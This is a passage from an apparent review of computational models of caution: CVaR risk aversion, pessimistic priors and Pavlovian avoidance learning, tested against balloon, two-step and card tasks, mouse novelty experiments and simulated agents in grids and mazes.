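The same reversal appears in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which psychologists often use to measure how much risk people take. A player pumps up a virtual balloon and earns a little money with each pump. The player can stop at any point and keep the money, but loses it if the balloon bursts. In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) simulated agents that were given five identical balloons and could pump each one at most eight times.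 Every pump had the same chance of bursting the balloon.

Sui and colleagues found that when agents knew the chance of a burst, the precommitted agent stopped earlier than the nested agent with the same α, unless both were risk-neutral. For example, if each pump earns 1 and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, a risk-neutral agent uses all eight pumps. At α = 0.6, the precommitted agent does best to stop after four, while the nested agent does equally well with five or six. They explain that an agent still pumping has had only good luck so far, so the precommitted agent's α keeps falling as it pumps.

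The number of pumps in a balloon task isn't enough to measure a player's risk aversion, because it doesn't show whether she is precommitted or nested. A player who knows the odds and always stops after four pumps has an α between 0.56 and 0.67 if she is precommitted, but between 0.4 and 0.5 if she is nested.

When the agents do not know the chance of bursting, they also have to learn it. In *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd gave agents Beta priors and compared a vague one, Beta(1, 1), with a much firmer one with the same mean, Beta(30, 30). The difference in value between the two is a bonus for having something left to discover, and its size depended on both the prior and α. In a version where the risk grew with each pump, they found that agents generally approached the best policy for their α with experience, but more slowly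 if they were more risk-averse.

All of these players were simulated. Sui and colleagues planned to fit the models to people's choices next, but in October 2026 Mahajan and Seymour still described the balloon work as early results.

### Risk aversion in the two-step task

The best-known attempt to find CVaR in human choices uses a different game, the two-step task. A player first chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own pair of further options, but sometimes to the other's pair. The player then chooses from that pair and either wins a reward or gets nothing. The chances of winning change gradually, so players have to keep learning.

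Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of a large group of people who had played this game. They compared a standard model, which values an option at its average estimated chance of reward, with one that uses the CVaR of the player's belief about that chance. They concluded that the risk-sensitive model was the better interpretation. According to Mahajan and Seymour, many of the players were highly risk-averse under this model.

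Risk aversion may also explain why some players seem slow to change their minds. Suppose a player has won five times out of six with option A and has never tried option B. Her belief about B's chance of paying has a mean of about 50% and a variance of 0.03. At α = 0.1 she values B at only about 0.2, the average of the worst tenth of what she thinks possible, so if A stops paying, she will be slow to switch. A model without risk aversion can account for this delay only as slow learning or as perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its results. Gagne and Dayan argue that fitting standard models to real players has led to risk aversion being mistaken for these.

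However, the caution in this model comes from uncertainty about the chances of reward. Economists distinguish risk aversion, a dislike of gambles with known odds, from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. The model's α mixes the two, and ambiguity probably accounts for much of it. If the experimenter told the player that B's chance of paying was exactly 50%, the spread in her belief would disappear and the model would value B at 0.5, whatever her α. If CVaR were applied to the rewards themselves, an agent with α at 0.5 or below would value B at zero even though it knew the odds, because half of the outcomes would still be nothing. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence that some people avoid options whose odds they are unsure of than that they would refuse a gamble with known odds.

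The model's parameters seem reasonably identifiable. Gagne and Dayan generated artificial choices from the fitted model and then fitted it again to those choices. The original and recovered values had rank correlations above 0.74 for every parameter except the one that controls how spread out the beliefs are, which had a correlation of 0.53. But Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that the two-step task was not designed to measure risk preferences and cannot separate the precommitted, nested and fixed versions of CVaR.

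### Choosing between decks of cards

A later study, *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* (Lin and Dolan, 2024), did fit a CVaR model to new human data, using a task meant to measure responses to uncertainty. People online chose repeatedly between two decks of cards. After each choice, they saw a card from each deck and gained or lost the difference between the two cards. Since they learned about both decks whichever they picked, they had no need to explore. In half of the blocks, the two decks had the same average but one was more variable.

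Lin and Dolan analysed data from two samples, one of 79 people and one of 91. Their CVaR model learns a distribution of card values by Bayes' rule, then averages only part of it. In both samples, it scored better than every alternative on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters. The usual version of CVaR averages the worst outcomes, but this one could also average the best, which makes an agent risk-seeking. This option was necessary because many players preferred the variable deck, especially when both decks were good.

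The fitted CVaR parameter correlated strongly with how often people chose the variable deck (0.81 in both samples). It therefore captures their preference, but a strong correlation was to be expected because Lin and Dolan estimated the parameter from the same choices. The study supports the idea that people differ in which part of a distribution they attend to. But the players faced only small losses in one-shot choices, so the study can't show how people handle a series of dangers, or whether they would refuse a small chance of a very bad outcome.

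### Learning more from bad surprises

An agent can become risk-averse without storing a distribution. Suppose it keeps a single estimate V of what a box is worth and adjusts it after each result in proportion to the prediction error, which is the result minus V. If the agent uses a learning rate η⁺ for positive errors and a higher rate η⁻ for negative ones, V will settle below the true average.

Say the agent sees inside many boxes of the labelled kind. V stops drifting where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

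0.975 × η⁺ × (1 − V) = 0.025 × η⁻ × (V + 20)

If the agent learns equally fast from good and bad surprises, V settles at the true average of 0.475. If it learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, V settles at about −0.02 and the agent walks away.

Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which people learned the values of stimuli whose rewards had the same average but different variances. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted their choices better than a standard learning model or one in which each extra unit of reward counted for less. People who learned more from bad surprises were more risk-averse. Brain scans also showed prediction errors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning about reward, and Niv and colleagues could infer the learned values from these signals.

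Asymmetric learning takes less computation than CVaR, which requires the agent to know the whole distribution of returns. Mahajan and Seymour still consider CVaR biologically plausible, because recordings from dopamine neurons and the prefrontal cortex suggest that brains may represent a range of possible rewards as well as an average.

Lin and Dolan's card game allowed a direct comparison between the CVaR model and a model with separate learning rates. The second model also predicted who would prefer the variable deck, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.77. But people tended to choose the more variable deck when both decks were good and the steadier one when both were poor. In simulations, the model with separate learning rates did not reproduce this shift. The CVaR model did, even though its α stayed constant. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors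 and risk-seeking*, had predicted such a shift from a theory of how the basal ganglia learn. According to that theory, better-than-expected options should make people seek risk, and worse-than-expected ones should make them avoid it.

The two accounts should be easiest to tell apart when an agent is told the odds and has no experience to learn from. An agent that maximises CVaR can refuse the first box based on its label. Asymmetric learning affects only values learned from outcomes, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to refuse. The Americans in Chapman and colleagues' survey chose between a sure sum and a gamble without any practice rounds, and most turned the gamble down. Earlier disappointments in life may have influenced them, but they had not yet had a bad outcome from this gamble.

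## Can observed behaviour separate a pessimistic prior from risk aversion?

Evidence gradually corrects a pessimistic prior but leaves a risk-averse objective unchanged, so the two should lead to different behaviour in the long run. The most detailed attempt to tell them apart, which used mice, failed. The mathematical explanation for this failure also suggests experiments that could succeed.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

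In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) gave mice two days to get used to an open arena, then added an unfamiliar object that brought neither food nor danger and filmed them from above. In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object with the nose forward and the tail behind. Only some later let their tails come close to it as well. These differences were stable, and the time a mouse spent within 7 cm of the object on the first day correlated strongly with the time it spent there on the second (r = 0.87).

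Shen et al. reanalysed the same 26 mice and sorted them into three groups. The twelve brave mice switched from cautious visits to confident ones, with the tail exposed, and visited less often after a period of frequent visits. The five intermediate mice also switched to confident visits, but their visits did not become less frequent afterwards. The nine timid mice never made a confident visit, although they kept coming back for short, cautious ones.

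The model treats each mouse as a planner that updates its beliefs, as in the BAMDP for the boxes. From a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object, the mouse can make a cautious or a confident visit lasting two, three or four turns. It believes that a predator might detect it during the visit and kill it before it gets back. A confident visit yields more information about the object, but a mouse detected during one is more likely to die. No predator ever came, so the danger exists only in the modelled mouse's beliefs.

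The imagined hazard rises with the length of the visit, as if a predator were slowly noticing the mouse. The probability of detection by turn τ is

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂) × (1 − θ₃) × … × (1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the extra danger of staying for one more turn and has its own Beta prior. Suppose a mouse puts θ₂ at 0.2 and θ₃ at 0.3. It then expects a three-turn visit to end in detection with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. If a run of safe two-turn visits lowers θ₂ to 0.05, the figure for three turns drops to about 0.34, even though the mouse has never stayed that long. Short visits therefore make longer ones look safer, which explains why visits lengthen. But only a three-turn visit can provide evidence about θ₃ itself, so a mouse that puts θ₃ very high may never test it. This is self-censoring within a visit as well as between visits.

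The mouse approaches at all because of an exploration bonus, which stands for its hope that the object is worth something. The bonus comes from a pool G that starts at G₀. Each turn at the object yields a reward of ωG and uses up that much of the pool, which also regrows by a fixed amount f every turn, up to its original size:

G(t + 1) = min{ (1 − ω) × G(t) + f, G₀ }

Regrowth makes sense if the mouse thinks the object might change, or if it forgets what it found.

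The mouse judges its prospects by nested CVaR, so a low α gives more weight to detection and death. It sets out when the bonus outweighs the perceived danger. In brave mice, the imagined hazard falls faster than the bonus runs down, and they move on to long, confident visits. In timid mice, the bonus runs down first, and they wait in the nest until the bonus has regrown enough to justify another short visit. Shen et al. predict that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, since every visit is safe, but the experiment ended too soon to check.

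### What the fitting could not decide

The model has nine parameters for each mouse. Six describe the prior (a mean and a standard deviation for each of θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄), and the other three are α, G₀ and f. Shen et al. fitted them by simulating the model under many parameter settings and keeping the settings that produced behaviour closest to the mouse's.

The results appear to support both explanations. The brave mice had a higher α and flexible priors that made long visits look fairly safe. The timid mice had a lower α and inflexible priors that made long visits look dangerous. All three groups started with similar expectations about the shortest visits, with average values of θ₂ between 0.22 and 0.28, which is consistent with every mouse beginning cautiously.

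However, many combinations of α and prior fit a single mouse's behaviour about equally well, so the parameters were not identifiable. A timid mouse could have a pessimistic prior and mild risk aversion, or a more optimistic prior and strong risk aversion. Shen et al. then fixed α at 1 for every mouse, which removes risk aversion, and could still fit the full range of behaviour equally well by varying the priors. They could not do this by varying only α while giving every mouse the same prior.

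The fits don't establish that the mice differed in their priors and not in their risk aversion, because the prior has six parameters and risk aversion has one. Some mice moved from two-turn to three-turn visits and never stayed for four. Fitting these mice requires a high θ₄ and a lower θ₃. Lowering α gives more weight to every kind of danger, so it can delay or prevent the switch to confident visits, but it can't affect the fourth turn alone. A fairer comparison would let only one number in the prior differ between mice, such as a factor that scales all the hazards together.

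Shen et al. also used too few statistics per mouse to determine all nine parameters. They summarised each brave mouse by five statistics, such as the time of its switch to confident visits, and each of the others by four. When they generated artificial behaviour from the fitted models and then fitted the models to it, they recovered G₀ and f well, but α and most of the prior's parameters poorly.

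A second group of mice shows how the two can be confused. Akiti and colleagues familiarised nine mice with the object, then surprised them with it in the arena. These mice began with a few guarded approaches but soon exposed their tails, and they spent more time near the object than mice that had never seen it. Familiarity should change what a mouse believes about an object, and the fitted hazard priors were lower and more certain than those of the brave mice in the main experiment. But the fitted α was also higher. If α is a lasting trait, there is no obvious reason for it to depend on whether a mouse has met an object before. Shen et al. call this result surprising and say they cannot verify that the difference in α is real. The most likely explanation is that the fitting procedure attributed part of a change in belief to a change in risk aversion.

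One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, asked for weaker claims about risk aversion, and Shen et al. now describe the brave mice as only "potentially more risk neutral". Another objected that many other models might capture such simple behaviour, and that nobody had shown that mice perform such complex calculations. Shen et al. replied that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare theirs with. They also accepted that a mouse might produce exactly the same behaviour by following a ready-made rule, without any planning.

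### A threat signal in place of a plan

Akiti and colleagues had already explained the behaviour with a model that involves no planning. In it, a mouse learns to predict the threat at each moment of an approach and tracks how uncertain each prediction is. While uncertainty is high, the mouse approaches guardedly even if it predicts little threat. Its prediction for the moment of contact starts above zero, and the starting value depends on how conspicuous the object is. Temporal-difference learning then adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it.

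At first this makes the mouse more afraid. The threat assigned to the object spreads back to the moments before contact, so the approach begins to look dangerous although nothing bad has happened. Later, as repeated contact proves harmless, all the predictions fall towards zero. A mouse with a low starting value never becomes frightened enough to stay away and eventually engages with the object. If the starting value is high, the predicted threat crosses a threshold, so the mouse stays away and stops learning.

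Neural evidence supports the model. Some dopamine neurons send signals to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In 15 mice, Akiti and colleagues found that those with larger dopamine responses there spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. They then destroyed these neurons in 17 mice and gave another 17 a sham operation. The mice without the neurons still began with guarded approaches, but they spent more time near the object and exposed their tails more often than the sham group.

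This shows that the neurons help to cause the caution, which model-fitting could not show. It does not settle which quantity in a planning model they affect, because a mouse would go closer to a harmless object whether it expected less danger or minded danger less. A high starting value for threat plays much the same role as the high mean of a pessimistic prior, and Shen et al. suggest that the dopamine signal might set either the prior on the hazard or how bad an encounter with the predator would be.

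Shen et al. describe an experiment in which Menegas and colleagues removed the same neurons from mice and then punished them with puffs of air at certain water spouts. These mice drew back at first, as normal mice did, but they stopped doing so and kept choosing the spouts that delivered the puffs. If the neurons only set a starting expectation, the mice should still have learned to avoid those spouts. The lesion therefore seems to have impaired learning about danger as well, although Shen et al. point out that the extra exposure may have accustomed the mice to the puffs.

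The two models make different long-run predictions for timid mice. Akiti and colleagues expect a mouse that has crossed the threshold to keep avoiding the object, because it no longer learns. In the planning model the bonus regrows, so the mouse returns from time to time and slowly gathers evidence that the object is safe. The timid mice kept returning, which favours the planning model, but only a longer experiment could show whether they would ever have become confident.

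### Why the two explanations look alike

CVaR has another definition, which explains why the fitting failed. Shen et al. use it in their planning equations. For a return Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξ × Z], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is a set of weights that multiply the outcome probabilities. No weight may exceed 1/α, and the reweighted probabilities must add up to 1. CVaR is the average under the least favourable weights within these limits.

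For the labelled box, with α at 0.25, those weights multiply the probability of harm by 4, from 0.025 to 0.1. This gives a value of −1.1, the same as averaging the worst quarter of outcomes.

An observer sees only the agent's choices, which depend on the reweighted probability. An agent that acts as if the probability of harm were 0.1 may believe 0.1 and be risk-neutral, believe 0.05 with an α of 0.5, or believe 0.025 with an α of 0.25. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) sets out a general method for inferring both a person's beliefs and their preferences from behaviour. But no method can separate a pessimistic prior from risk aversion if both lead to the same choice in every situation in the data.

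We might hope that learning would break the tie, since a belief changes with evidence and α doesn't. An illustration with invented numbers shows that it need not. Suppose a pessimist is risk-neutral and has a Beta(4, 36) prior, so it starts with counts of 4 harmful and 36 harmless boxes. A risk-averse agent has a Beta(1, 39) prior and an α of 0.25. Both look one box ahead. After they have seen n safe boxes and no harmful ones, the pessimist's estimate of the hazard is

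4/(40 + n)

The risk-averse agent's estimate is 1/(40 + n), but CVaR multiplies it by 4, so it acts on

4 × 1/(40 + n) = 4/(40 + n)

These are equal for every n. Both agents refuse at first and become willing to open a box once they have seen 45 safe ones. If no box is ever harmful, an observer could never tell the agents apart by their choices.

The two agents still match when planning many boxes ahead if a harmful box would end the task and the risk-averse agent uses nested CVaR. Both then assign the same reweighted probability to disaster at every step, so they agree on the value of every plan. The mice in the model were in much the same position. The death they imagined would have ended their visits, and since no predator came, each visit could only add to their counts of harmless experience. The match is less exact for the mice because α affects both the chance of detection and the chance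 of dying once detected.

Risk aversion can obscure how much harm an agent expects, but the agent's behaviour still shows how much evidence it takes to change that expectation. The two agents' counts both add up to 40, and this total determines how quickly n safe boxes change their behaviour. In their recovery analysis, Shen et al. likewise found signs that α does not obscure how flexible a mouse's prior is.

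### One harmful box

The two agents stop matching after the first harmful box, which adds 1 to each agent's count of harmful boxes. If that box comes after n safe ones, the pessimist acts on 5/(41 + n). The risk-averse agent has a count of 2, which CVaR multiplies by 4, so it acts on 8/(41 + n).

After the same accident, the pessimist needs 20 additional safe boxes to become willing again, while the risk-averse agent needs 83. The risk-averse agent started with the more optimistic prior, which is why a single harmful box doubles its count of harmful boxes but raises the pessimist's only from 4 to 5.

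In the long run the two agents make opposite choices. Suppose 2% of boxes are harmful and both agents see thousands of them opened. Each ends up believing that the hazard is about 0.02. The pessimist values opening at 1 − 21 × 0.02 = 0.58 and opens. The risk-averse agent acts as if the hazard were 0.08, values opening at −0.68 and eventually refuses for good. It might open boxes for a while after an early run of safe ones, since there is a 40% chance that the first 45 are all safe, but it would stop as it saw more boxes opened.

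An experiment needs a true hazard between 1 in 84 and 1 in 21 to separate the pessimist from an agent with an α of 0.25. In that range, the pessimist opens boxes and the other agent refuses. Both end up opening safer boxes and refusing more dangerous ones. The mouse experiment could not separate them because its true hazard was zero.

### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct test removes the need to learn by labelling the boxes with trustworthy odds. An experimenter could vary those odds until each participant switches from opening to refusing. A risk-neutral person should switch at about 1 in 21, whatever her prior. Someone who switches at 1 in 84 has an α of 0.25, or another kind of risk aversion with the same effect. The experimenter could then give the same person unlabelled boxes. Because α is already known, any further caution would have to come from her beliefs about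 those boxes.

Researchers can't run this test on mice, which can't be told the odds, but they have used parts of it with people. In *Catch and Spawn*, Güney, Kapadia and colleagues had 272 people play a fishing game in which the risk rose, stayed constant or fell as they went on. Players either knew the probabilities or didn't. Such a comparison can show how much caution remains when people know the odds. To estimate each person's prior, researchers would need to have the same people play under both conditions and fit a model to their choices. The American survey, in which most people refused a favourable bet with stated odds, already makes it unlikely that pessimistic priors account for all human caution.

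A test with real but rare harm would suit both mice and people. For mice, the object could release a puff of air on about one visit in fifty. Shen et al. similarly ask whether mice would cut back their visits after being detected, as their model predicts. For people, the balloon task already has this feature, because balloons burst. *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement* reports a study that fitted a five-parameter model to adolescents' behaviour in the task. The model's parameters include each player's initial belief about the chance of a burst, the rate at which experience changes that belief, a separate weight for losses and a risk preference.

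In principle this allows the separation that the mouse data did not, because the initial belief fades with experience and the weight on losses doesn't. But a player whose belief changes very slowly will look much like one who weighs losses heavily, at least over a short game. Cautious players also stop pumping early, so they see fewer bursts and provide the least evidence about why they are cautious. The model that Sui and colleagues simulated, with a Beta prior and an α for each player, would face the same difficulties if it were fitted to human choices.

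Under forced exposure, where the experimenter opens the boxes or places the mouse beside the object, cautious individuals learn as much as bold ones. Shen et al. expect this to speed up the change to confident visits. But forced exposure alone would not separate a pessimistic prior from risk aversion, because in a harmless world the pessimist and the risk-averse agent in the example both change their minds after being shown 45 safe boxes. The experiment also has to include occasional real harm, so that some risk remains when the learning is over.

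In the human bee games, full feedback included the outcomes of bees that players had avoided. This was a mild form of forced exposure, and it reduced avoidance. But in the basic game, each variety of bee was either always friendly or always dangerous. A player who had learned the rule faced no risk from the friendly bees, so even a very risk-averse player had no reason to avoid them.

The remaining option is to test the same individual in several environments. Shen et al. proposed this to a reviewer who asked how to separate the two explanations, reasoning that it is hard to convince an animal that any one environment will stay the same. An agent that thinks its environment may change has reason to discount old evidence, and if it does, its prior never fades completely. If the pessimist with the Beta(4, 36) prior counts only the last 30 boxes, its estimate of the hazard never falls below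 4/70, or about 0.057, however many safe boxes it sees, so it never stops refusing. Caution that persists after long experience therefore does not prove risk aversion.

Using several environments also solves a practical problem with the test of rare harm. With a single hazard of 0.02, the test would identify only people whose α is below 0.42, because anyone less risk-averse would open the boxes. If participants spend long enough in environments with different hazards, with forced exposure in each, researchers can estimate each person's α from the highest hazard at which they still open boxes.

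The design assumes that people form new beliefs in each environment while their risk aversion stays the same. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* provides some evidence against the first assumption. Participants did two tasks, one about gains and one about losses. As the researchers had predicted, a model in which each person brought a single prior to both tasks fitted better than one that allowed a different prior in each, and it did so in both blocks of the experiment.

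If people carry their priors between environments in this way, then caution in every environment does not favour risk aversion over pessimism as the explanation. The study compared one prior with two, rather than a prior with a risk-averse objective, so it does not show how much of the participants' behaviour a stable α could have explained instead. An experiment with several environments would have to measure how quickly caution changes within each one, as well as whether the same people are cautious in all of them. Telling participants the odds avoids the problem, provided that they believe them.

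## How does a separate avoidance system produce caution?

The third agent at the unfamiliar box calculates that opening it is worth 0.37 but walks away. Its beliefs and objective are sound, so its caution has to come from another system that competes with the calculation. The best-known theory of such a system came from the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who inferred how it works from the effects of anti-anxiety drugs.

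### Gray's behavioural inhibition system

McNaughton (2011), in *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, traces the theory back to the psychologist Neal Miller, who in the 1940s gave hungry rats both food and electric shocks in a straight alley. The rats ran part of the way to the food, stopped, and dithered. A barbiturate, which doctors then prescribed for anxiety, shifted the balance between approach and avoidance without abolishing either.

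Gray proposed that these drugs act on a behavioural inhibition system. According to his *Précis of The neuropsychology of anxiety* (1982), the system compares what an animal predicts with what it senses. If the two don't match, or the animal predicts something unpleasant, the system interrupts what the animal is doing and makes it more alert and attentive. Gray identified anxiety with activity in this system, which he placed mainly in the hippocampus and the septum, a nearby region that regulates the hippocampus.

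His main evidence was that anti-anxiety drugs and damage to these regions have similar effects on animals, most of them rats. Both impair passive avoidance, in which the animal has to hold back to avoid a shock. McNaughton also lists tasks in which neither affects performance, such as skilled escape, and some in which both improve it. In two-way active avoidance, for example, a rat avoids shocks by running back and forth between two compartments, so it must keep returning to a place where it has been shocked. A less inhibited rat learns this faster. In *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, Gray and McNaughton mention 51 reports of this improvement after damage to the septum.

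Animals with either kind of damage lose the ability to hold back from something they are inclined to do, but they are no less sensitive to shock and their learned fear is not generally weakened. Gray and McNaughton describe an experiment in which rats with damage to the fibres connected to the hippocampus had no trouble staying still in a running wheel to avoid a shock. But if the rats had first learned to avoid shocks by running, they had trouble for a while when they had to stay still instead.

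The theory has also made successful predictions. Gray first proposed it on the basis of one drug and a handful of behaviours. McNaughton (2022) reports in *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models* that later drugs with different chemistry, such as buspirone, also fitted it. The drugs don't match the brain damage in every effect. For example, only the drugs lower arousal. Both also make rats worse at finding their way in a water maze, which is hard to describe as a loss of caution.

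Some similar evidence comes from people. *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2014) compared seven epilepsy patients who had a damaged hippocampus with 12 healthy volunteers. Both groups played a game much like Bach's later one, with tokens and a sleeping predator. The patients spent less time in the safe part of the grid, and when the predator woke, it caught them 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the volunteers. Yet overall, the two groups' estimates of the danger did not differ.

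The patients' lack of caution is therefore unlikely to come from a more optimistic belief about the predator. They might instead have lost an avoidance system or given less weight to losses, and the study can't separate these two explanations. Bach and colleagues also could not rule out slight damage to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, or an effect of the patients' epilepsy drugs on anxiety.

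Anti-anxiety drugs do not make everyone less cautious. *Advancing the defensive explanation for anxiety disorders* reports that lorazepam reduced conflict-related behaviour in people who were not prone to anxiety but increased it in those who were.

### Holding back and pulling away

Gray's system produces anxiety, which is different from fear. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors and anxiety* explains that fear makes an animal flee or freeze when danger is present, while anxiety holds it back from going somewhere that might be dangerous. In rodents, fear depends more on the amygdala, and anxiety more on the ventral hippocampus. The evidence for this division in people is mixed, according to *Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality*.

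A Pavlovian fear response is automatic, whereas Gray's system interrupts an action so that the animal can assess the risk, which is often worth doing. The pause itself could still be calculated or automatic. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, suggests testing this by penalizing the pause and seeing whether it fades.

In negative automaintenance, an animal keeps making a response that reduces its reward. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) recounts the classic case, in which pigeons learn that a light predicts food and peck at the light, although pecking does nothing to produce the food. The experimenter then delivers food only if the pigeon does not peck. The pigeons keep pecking and lose food as a result. Whenever a pigeon happens not to peck, food follows the light, which strengthens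 the association that makes it peck.

Defensive responses can be harmful in the same way. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites a rat experiment by Laughlin and colleagues in which a quarter of the animals failed to learn to avoid a signalled shock because they froze when they needed to move.

### Two learners and a weight

Mahajan and colleagues represented this conflict with a model called Pavlovian avoidance learning. Two learners train on the same experience, and a weight determines how much each one influences the agent's actions.

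The instrumental learner stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action that leads to a reward or punishment R and a new state s′, it calculates a prediction error δ and adjusts the value:

δ = R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here α is a learning rate, not the α of CVaR. The instrumental learner counts rewards and punishments together, so a large reward can offset a punishment.

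The Pavlovian learner ignores rewards. Its only input is pain = −min(R, 0), which is 20 if R is −20 and 0 if R is positive. It stores one value for each state, the amount of pain to expect there and afterwards:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α × [pain + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

This value supports withdrawal, whichever action caused the pain. With ω as the weight on the Pavlovian learner, the model gives each action a propensity ρ:

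withdrawing: ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × V_p(s)

any other action: ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a)

The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ρ(s, a)/τ), so it usually takes the action with the highest propensity but sometimes tries another. A higher τ makes its choices more random.

In the simplest version ω is constant. In the flexible version it depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The model tracks this with Pearce-Hall associability, a running average of the size of the prediction errors, whether good or bad:

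Ω ← (1 − α_Ω × α) × Ω + α_Ω × α × |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The constant α_Ω determines how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into the weight ω. Surprising outcomes raise ω, which makes the agent withdraw more readily. As outcomes become predictable, ω falls and the agent relies more on its calculations.

### Back to the box

Suppose an experimenter has made an agent open so many of the original boxes, 3% of which are harmful, that its estimates have settled. Q(open) is 0.37 and Q(refuse) is 0. The average pain is 0.03 × 20, so V_p is 0.6. With ω at 0.5, the propensities are

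open: 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185

refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The agent will usually refuse, even though its instrumental learner correctly values opening at 0.37. With ω at 0.1, the instrumental learner contributes 0.333 towards opening and the avoidance system contributes 0.06 against it, so the agent will usually open. The two contributions are equal when ω is about 0.38.

If the weight is flexible, the agent's choice depends on what the boxes are like. If none of them is harmful, V_p falls to zero and the surprises eventually stop, so the agent opens them. But if 3% are harmful, the surprises never stop. A harmless box is 0.63 better than the agent expects and a harmful one is 20.37 worse, which makes the average surprise about 1.22. If κ is above about 0.31, this keeps ω above 0.38, and the agent will still tend to refuse after it has learned the odds fully. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge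 that associability can't distinguish between different kinds of uncertainty. It rises with the aleatoric uncertainty of a familiar gamble as it does with the epistemic uncertainty of a new situation.

When the experimenter stops forcing the agent to open boxes, the agent's fear starts to fade. V_p changes on every visit, and a refusal counts as a visit without pain. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ω fixed at 0.5, five refusals in a row lower V_p from 0.6 to 0.35, and opening once more has a higher propensity than refusing. Q(open), however, changes only when the agent opens a box, so if one unlucky box makes it negative, refusing will never correct it. In this example, the instrumental learner is therefore more likely than the fear system to cause lasting self-censoring. In a maze, however, the agent can avoid the painful places altogether, and then it cannot unlearn its fear of them.

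### Pain and steps

Mahajan and colleagues first tested the model in a simulated grid. The agent started in one corner and got a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Some squares on the way were painful, and each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went sideways by accident. They ran each version of the agent for 1,000 episodes, measuring safety by its total pain and efficiency by its total steps.

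Compared with an agent that had no fear system, agents with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.5 suffered less pain but took more steps. At 0.9, the agent was so reluctant to risk pain that it struggled to find the goal. It did badly on both measures because an episode ended only when it reached the goal. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with a weight of 0.5, the safest of the three fixed weights, and took far fewer steps. Its weight was higher early on and settled at 0.42, rather than falling to zero, because the accidental moves kept causing surprises.

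The flexible agent also adapted better when the goal moved to another corner halfway through a test, reported in the appendix to *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. It found the new location efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 stuck more rigidly to its old behaviour.

These comparisons somewhat favour the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best α_Ω and κ in each environment but tested only three fixed weights. They claim only that some settings of the flexible weight ease the trade-off. In their appendix, each of three further environments has its own best fixed weight, so flexibility may help mainly because the agent doesn't need to know that weight in advance.

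The agents with a fear system also had a head start, because they had already learned which moves led away from pain by training in the same grid with the rewards removed. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, which could have given animals suitable ways to withdraw. But an animal's instincts can't include the layout of a place it has never been, so some of the agents' safety in the simulations may come from knowledge that a real animal would lack.

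The model also doesn't explain why an animal is wary of something new before anything has happened. In the grid, V_p and Ω both start at zero, so the agent is not afraid until it has been hurt. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that V_p could start above zero for unfamiliar things, and point to the dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum that make mice avoid new objects. With that change, the avoidance system would have its own pessimistic prior.

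### A reward the agent never learns about

A second simulation shows how a fixed weight can lead to self-censoring. The agent is in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. To reach the larger reward, it has to cross a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right side is only slightly better, and an agent without a fear system visits the two sides about equally often.

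As the fixed weight increases, the agent turns left more often and learns less about the right side. The reward on the right can raise the value of the square before it only when the agent reaches the reward, and that square can then raise the value of the one before it. If the agent rarely gets that far, the increase in value never reaches the junction. The instrumental learner then undervalues the right side, even though it is working correctly. Someone who examined only the instrumental values might conclude that the agent had a pessimistic prior.

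Too much fear can also increase pain. In a grid with three routes of varying painfulness, a higher fixed weight made the agent safer up to about 0.7. Beyond that, the agent tried to stay on painless squares and took so long to find the goal that accidental moves could cause it more pain overall. In an appendix example intended as a model of chronic pain, the agent starts in a painful place and can move or stay still. With a constant fear of moving, it often stays there and remains in pain, whereas the flexible agent overcomes the fear and reaches the goal.

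Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some anxiety and chronic pain might result from failing to reduce the weight on fear as a situation becomes predictable, rather than from too much fear in general. They also report that a flexible weight fitted human choices better than a fixed one in a virtual-reality experiment.

### Distance and control

An earlier model by Rigoli and colleagues also combines a calculating controller with a Pavlovian one, but the balance between them depends on the threat rather than on surprise. The Pavlovian controller gains influence when the threat is close and when the animal has little control over it.

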